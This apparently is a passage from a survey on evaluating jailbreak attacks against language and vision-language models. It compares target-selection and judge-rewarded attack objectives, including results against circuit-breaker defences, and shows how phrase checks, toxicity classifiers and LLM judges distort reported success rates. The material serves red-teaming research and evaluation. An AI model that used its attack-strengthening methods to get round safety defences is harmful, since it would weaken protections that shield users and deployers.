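| Model | Usual opening, 20 tokens | Usual opening, 40 tokens | Selected opening, 20 tokens | Selected opening, 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
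| Llama-2 | 13.0 | 26.1 | 24.0 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3 | 12.8 | 16.4 | 54.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1 | 16.8 | 16.5 | 45.0 | 53.5 |
| Gemma-2 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 42.0 | 51.0 |

The longer suffix made little difference on the three newer models with the usual opening, but it added 8 to 15 points on every model with a selected opening. Better optimization therefore produces a stronger attack when the target tends to lead to real answers. Switching to a selected opening produced the largest gain when Zhu and colleagues optimized the whole prompt instead of a suffix, raising success on Llama-3 from 14.1% to 79.5%.

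Zhu and colleagues also tried accepting any of several openings $a_k$, with the loss $-\log \sum_k p(a_k \mid x, q)$. This loss reaches zero if any one opening has all the probability. Rahmatullaev and colleagues, who optimized images, instead drew one phrase at random at each step, which favors images that make every phrase likely. With four openings that can't occur together, the average loss under random drawing can't fall below $\ln 4 = 1.39$ nats. Accepting several openings raised success on Llama-3.1 from 45.0% to 60.0% with the short suffix but changed the other models' results by only about two points.

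Nothing about the selection requires a text attack, so the same procedure could supply targets for images. There is no well-known test of this.

### Rewarding answers that a judge accepts

Geisler and colleagues change the targets during the attack, using sampled answers and a judge's scores. Their ablation on Llama 3 8B suggests that sampling alone adds little. The attack succeeded 35% of the time with the fixed agreeing opening as its target, and adding one random answer per step left the rate almost unchanged. The rate rose to 56% when the attack also kept the most likely harmful answer found so far, and to 73% when it also included the model's most probable answer.

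The method made the most difference against circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal state when it produces harmful content. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time with the usual objective and 23% with the judged reward. For requests where the attack had already worked on the undefended model, starting from those successful answers raised the rate to 50%. A fixed-target loss using openings selected by Zhu and colleagues' method reached only 14%. A low success rate can therefore reflect a poor objective rather than a strong defence. However, the attack scored only the first 128 tokens of each answer, and the defended model often began to stutter later in its answers.

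It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to images. The main text attack generates hundreds of candidate prompts at each step and picks the best. When the judged reward was used to pick, even random changes worked much better than the standard attack. PGD on an image follows the gradient and has no such selection step. Geisler and colleagues' PGD version for text is a closer comparison, and its gains on the Llama models were smaller, from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 8B and from 17% to 22% on Llama 2 7B.

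Using a judge during the attack also creates a new risk, because the optimizer can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In an invented example, 3% of a model's answers are useful and 6% are alarming but irrelevant texts that the judge wrongly accepts. Both are rewarded as successes, but the attack reinforces the irrelevant texts more often because they appear twice as often in the samples. If the same judge then measures the ASR, the rate rises even if the model's answers never become more useful.

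Checking with a second judge can reveal some of this. Zhu and colleagues used one judge both to choose openings and to measure success, but found similar relative gains with three other judges. Geisler and colleagues used one judge for the reward in their PGD version and another to measure success, and success still rose on all five models. However, both judges come from HarmBench and may share some errors.

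The same question arises for attacks that don't optimize pixels. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (Cui, Pang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write the text of an attack and a description from which an image generator draws the picture. The training reward is a judge's score from 1 to 5. GPT-4o was both the model under attack and the judge, and the success rate was 82.02%. When Seed 2.0 scored the same answers, the rate was 81.13%, so the attacker probably didn't mainly exploit quirks of GPT-4o's judging. However, both judges followed the same scoring instructions and could have made the same mistakes.

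## How does the choice of target distort reported success rates?

Reported success rates tend to overstate an image's effectiveness when the judge measures the same property that the loss rewarded. Toxicity classifiers favour images trained on insults. Checks for refusal phrases favour images trained to make the model agree or stop refusing, and the loss on held-out answers favours images that make the model reproduce the wording of the targets. In one comparison of two images, the newer objective led the older one by 5.7 or 38.7 percentage points, depending on the judge.

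### Two images and four judges

For that comparison, Kim and colleagues tested a clean image, an image trained to continue hateful text, and a mixed image whose training also included insults after harmless phrases. They had GPT-4o and three other judges score the answers. The table gives success rates in per cent for AdvBench requests on InstructBLIP.

| Judge | Clean | Continuation | Mixed | Mixed minus continuation |
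|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 1.2 | 4.8 | 43.5 | 38.7 |
| Detoxify | 0.6 | 7.8 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.1 | 77.9 | 83.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | 14.3 | 48.3 | 76.4 | 28.1 |

All four judges rank the images in the same order, but the measured effect of the older objective depends on the judge. Relative to the clean image, the continuation image achieves 9% of the mixed image's gain with Perspective API, 16% with Detoxify, 55% with GPT-4o and 73% with Llama Guard 3. Anyone who used only Perspective API would conclude that training on a hateful corpus hardly works on this model.

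The judges apply very different tests. Perspective API and Detoxify each score six kinds of abusive language, such as threats and identity attacks, and an answer counts as a success if any score exceeds 0.5. Llama Guard 3 labels answers safe or unsafe. GPT-4o rates them from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a success. Its average ratings were 8.5 for the mixed image, 6.7 for the continuation image and 2.6 for the third image. Rescaled to run from 0 to 100, these averages put the mixed image 20 points ahead of the continuation image, compared with 28 points when only 10s count.

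Llama Guard 3 shows a small lead partly because it already flagged 62.1% of the answers with the clean image, which left little room for an increase. On LLaVA-1.5, it flagged only 16.9% with the clean image and showed a lead of 33.1 points, compared with 13.6 for Perspective API. Toxicity classifiers therefore don't always show the largest lead for the mixed image, although they did on InstructBLIP, which produced abusive language much more often.

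The judge also affects which image a researcher would pick as the best. When Kim and colleagues loosened the limit on pixel changes for LLaVA-1.5 from 32/255 to 64/255, the share of AdvBench answers that Detoxify flagged fell from 14.6% to 4.8%, while the share that Llama Guard 3 flagged rose from 57.9% to 81.4%. On InstructBLIP, removing the limit cut the share that Detoxify flagged from 43.7% to 5.4%, but Llama Guard 3 still flagged more than 80%.

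### What a toxicity score measures

A toxicity classifier will probably miss dangerous instructions that are politely worded, because they contain no insult, threat or obscenity. It will also flag an insult that doesn't address the request.

The second kind of error probably explains much of the mixed image's score on InstructBLIP. Detoxify found an identity attack in 34.9% of the AdvBench answers generated with the mixed image, compared with 0.3% with the continuation image and none with the clean one. AdvBench prompts are mostly requests for help with things like hacking and fraud, so many of the flagged answers probably contained unrequested abuse.

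Toxicity scores also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. With a clean image, Perspective API flagged 0.1% of LLaVA-1.5's answers on AdvBench and 45.1% on RealToxicityPrompts, the set of toxic sentence openings. Llama Guard 3 flagged 16.9% on AdvBench and 12.9% on RealToxicityPrompts. A model's answer can contain toxic words just because it repeats the prompt. Kim and colleagues noticed LLaVA-1.5 doing this and changed their instruction to discourage it.

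### Answers that merely don't refuse

Checking answers for refusal phrases can inflate the reported success rate, because any answer that contains none of the listed phrases, such as "I'm sorry", counts as a success. An image optimized to produce "Sure, here is", or to make refusal phrases unlikely, can therefore count as a success even if the model gives no help.

Evidence on the size of this bias comes mainly from text attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight text attacks on three open models, using 50 AdvBench requests. One was the suffix attack of Zou and colleagues, which uses an agreeing prefix as its target. The table compares the suffix attack's success rates, in per cent, as measured by a phrase check and by a larger Qwen3 model that judged how specific and convincing each answer was.

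| Model | Phrase check, no attack | Phrase check, suffix | Qwen3 judge, no attack | Qwen3 judge, suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 34 | 0 | 18 |
| Vicuna 7B | 30 | 90 | 24 | 34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 | 74 | 0 | 28 |

On Vicuna, the suffix added 60 points according to the phrase check but only 10 according to the Qwen3 judge.

The largest gap was for an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It scored 96.0% on the phrase check and 2.7% with the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. But for an attack based on persuasion, Vicuna's score was lower on the phrase check (92%) than with the Qwen3 judge (100%), perhaps because some useful answers contained a listed phrase.

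Image attacks produce similar gaps. *Red Teaming GPT-4V* (2024) reports that the printed-text attack FigStep succeeded on MiniGPT-4 99.86% of the time when success meant the absence of refusal phrases, but 35.99% of the time when Llama Guard judged the responses. Optimized images can also make a model produce gibberish, which a phrase check can count as a success because it contains no refusal. For this reason, Geng and colleagues chose not to rely on a phrase check when measuring whether models had understood their images.

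### The dispute over a transfer result

Schaeffer and colleagues raise several of these objections to the work of Niu and colleagues, who reported that images trained towards agreeing answers also worked on models not used in the optimization. Schaeffer and colleagues had found almost no such transfer. They aren't sure why the results differ, but they suspect the scoring.

Niu and colleagues say they counted an answer as a success if it didn't begin with a listed refusal, so nonsense counted. The successes included direct harmful answers, answers that partly described a harmful picture, and answers that repeated the request and gave little information. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the paper emphasizes the total and doesn't explain how answers were sorted into these types. The objection is weaker for rates that count only direct harmful answers, such as the 59% on mPLUG-Owl2, but those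 rates still depend on the unexplained sorting.

The lack of baseline rates is a more serious problem. Schaeffer and colleagues tested LLaVA without an image on one of the paper's own examples of successful transfer, a request for fake news about a political candidate. The model again invented a financial scandal, in an answer they call almost identical to the original. We can't tell from one example how often this would happen, but it means the original answer is no evidence that the image worked.

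They also object that the images started as harmful pictures, such as a grenade, and that the typed requests were on related subjects. If describing the picture can count as a success, the starting picture could raise the success rate without any optimization. However, Niu and colleagues write that the images in their main white-box experiment can start from uniform grey. They used the harmful photographs in a separate version of the attack, which adds a small change to existing pictures, so this objection may not apply to all of their results.

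There is no well-known reply from Niu and colleagues.

### The loss on held-out answers

Researchers can evaluate an attack without a judge by measuring the loss on request-answer pairs held out of the optimization. Schaeffer and colleagues report this loss alongside ratings from Claude 3 Opus because it is quick to calculate. But they warn that it measures only how likely the model is to give the target answer, so it doesn't count equally harmful answers in different words.

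The loss can also be low when the model doesn't help with the request. AdvBench's training and test targets follow the same formula, "Sure" followed by a restatement of the request. If an image makes the model open this way, the loss will be low on the test pairs too, whatever the model writes next.

The loss can understate an image's effect when the targets are longer and more varied. One of Schaeffer and colleagues' images partly transferred to three close relatives of the attacked model. The held-out loss fell only slightly, but Claude's score more than doubled. The models had apparently become much more compliant but only slightly more likely to use the target wording.

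### Empty jailbreaks

In an empty jailbreak, the model doesn't refuse but gives no useful help. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, became interested in the problem when they tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for jailbreaking GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. The published example was a truncated answer that seemed to contain bomb-making instructions. The full answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

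Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 harmful requests and an automated evaluator. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal ($r = 1$ if so, otherwise 0), and rates how specific ($s$) and convincing ($c$) it is from 1 to 5. The score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}.$$

The evaluator gives 0 to a refusal or to an answer with the lowest rating on both scales, and 0.5 to an answer rated 3 on both. It therefore measures the model's ability to answer as well as its willingness. The score can't show that the instructions would work, since a wrong answer can be specific and convincing.

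Souly and colleagues tested the evaluator by having five people rate 1,361 answers that language models gave under 17 text jailbreaks. They put all scores on a 0-to-1 scale and compared several judges with the human ratings. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse.

| Judge | Average score minus human score | Rank correlation with people |
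|---|---|---|
| Refusing phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| PAIR's judge prompt | +0.152 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT evaluator | +0.012 | 0.846 |

The phrase check overestimated success by almost half the scale and tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order from people. The moderation filter, one of the automated tools that Qi and colleagues used in the 2023 corpus study, almost never flagged harmless answers. But on answers that people considered at least partly harmful, its score was off by 0.761 on average.

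PAIR, a text attack, has its judge rate how far an answer violates ethical, legal or safety guidelines. Kim and colleagues instruct GPT-4o in nearly the same words and also ask it to evaluate how toxic the text is, but their instructions don't include the request that prompted the text.

Souly and colleagues think that empty jailbreaks are common because jailbreaks often damage a model's ability to answer. They tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so that only its ability could vary. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to lower both the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. The exam test would suit jailbreak images well, since a researcher could give a VLM ordinary exam questions with and without the image.

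All of this evidence comes from text models, and Souly and colleagues say it is unclear whether StrongREJECT suits multimodal ones. When the whole request is typed, the evaluator can judge the answer from the text alone. Encoder-matching attacks are harder to judge because they put part of the request in the image, and the typed part can be so vague that an evaluator without the image couldn't tell whether the answer was on topic.

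### Errors in better judges

Schaeffer and colleagues found that two standard classifiers, Llama Guard 2 and the HarmBench classifier, often disagreed with the researchers' own judgement of the answers. They therefore left both out of their results and relied on Claude 3 Opus, but they don't report how often the classifiers disagreed with them. The HarmBench classifier did well in Souly and colleagues' test, but that test used answers from text models. VLMs attacked through an image may give answers that it judges less accurately, such as harmful but irrelevant ones, which Chen and colleagues found it often accepts.

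Claude also selected the generated answers used as one of the training targets, so an image that made a model imitate those answers would have an advantage that might not reflect greater usefulness. The AdvBench results don't have this problem, because Claude had no part in choosing those targets.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human labels on 596 answers. It reports precision, the share of answers a judge labels as successful jailbreaks that people label the same way, and recall, the share of human-labeled successes that the judge also labels as successes. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

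A judge's reported success rate equals the true rate times the judge's recall, divided by its precision. If people would call 40% of the answers harmful, and precision stayed the same, the reported rate would be about 47% with the classifier and from about 3% to about 30% with the chat models.

Harmless framing around a harmful answer also reversed the chat models' verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time, and a single refusing sentence at the start did so between 39% and 88% of the time. This could bias comparisons between targets. If one image makes the model open with "Sure" and another leaves an apology before the same instructions, a chat model judging the answers might count only the first as a success.

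### More attempts and more false successes

Many studies count a request as a success if any of several answers passes. This gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts a share $f$ of failed answers, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $N$ answers is

$$1 - (1-f)^N.$$

With $f$ = 2%, this is about 10% for five answers, the number that Geng and colleagues sample. For 100 answers, it is 87%.

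*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects for such errors by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, which sharply lowered several rates. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that relies on many attempts, had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected rate.

Extra attempts also produce real successes. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests with no attack at all. With one answer per request, the success rate was zero under all three judges. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% under a check for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge. One researcher's informal reading of the answers gave about 42%. A jailbreak image that gets many attempts per request should therefore be compared with a no-attack baseline that gets the same number.

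The number of attempts can change which attack looks better. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites requests had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for one that uses fictional scenarios. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one and gave the fictional attack five answers instead of one, the rates became 16% and 66%.

### Test requests that resemble the training set

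A held-out request may still be very similar to one from training. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 in AdvBench. A random split into 416 training and 104 test requests would on average put about 19 of these in the training set and 5 in the test set. An image could then succeed on those five without working on new kinds of requests. Nguyen and colleagues avoided some of this repetition by using a 50-request subset without near-duplicates.

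The choice of test set can reverse the ranking of two targets, as it did for Wang and colleagues' corpus and agreement images. Each image did better on the test set closer to its training text, so neither result shows which target is better in general.

### Chance and the baseline

Many of the differences between targets are small enough to be chance. For a true success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points with 40 requests, 10 with 100 and 4 with all 520 in AdvBench. Comparisons that use the same requests for both images can be more precise. Schaeffer and colleagues saw rates fluctuate by about 10 points in either direction just from sampling new answers, even without adversarial images. They point out that many of the differences in Niu and colleagues' transfer results are only about 5 points.

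Kim and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 flagged 58.6% of LLaVA-1.5's AdvBench answers with the mixed image, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points over three runs. Yet the rate varied by 28 points depending on when they stopped the optimization. The rates would probably have varied more across runs if each run had trained a new image, so the three runs may have reused one image and only sampled new answers. In that case, the small deviation doesn't measure how much the result depends on the particular image, which would require training a new image for each run.

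Subtracting a baseline removes the successes that would have happened anyway, provided that the baseline uses the same requests, typed instructions, judge and number of attempts, together with an ordinary picture. It also removes some of the judge's errors. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the true success rates with the ordinary picture and the jailbreak image, $\rho$ the judge's recall, and $f_0$ and $f_1$ the shares of failed answers that it wrongly accepts in each case. The measured gain is

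$$\rho\,(p_1 - p_0) + f_1(1 - p_1) - f_0(1 - p_0).$$

If the judge has the same false acceptance rate in both cases, so that $f_0 = f_1 = f$, this becomes $(\rho - f)(p_1 - p_0)$. The measured gain is smaller than the true gain, but it is zero when the image has no effect.

A phrase check can report a false gain when the jailbreak image changes how the model fails. Suppose the true success rate is 10% with both an ordinary image and the jailbreak image. With the ordinary image, nearly all failures are refusals, and the check wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes. The jailbreak image turns many refusals into gibberish, so the check now counts 60% of failures as successes. The measured success rate rises by $0.9 \times (0.60 - 0.05)$, or 49.5 percentage points, although the model is no more useful to the attacker. Reading a sample of the answers would reveal the problem, as it did when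 Vicuna translated requests instead of answering them.
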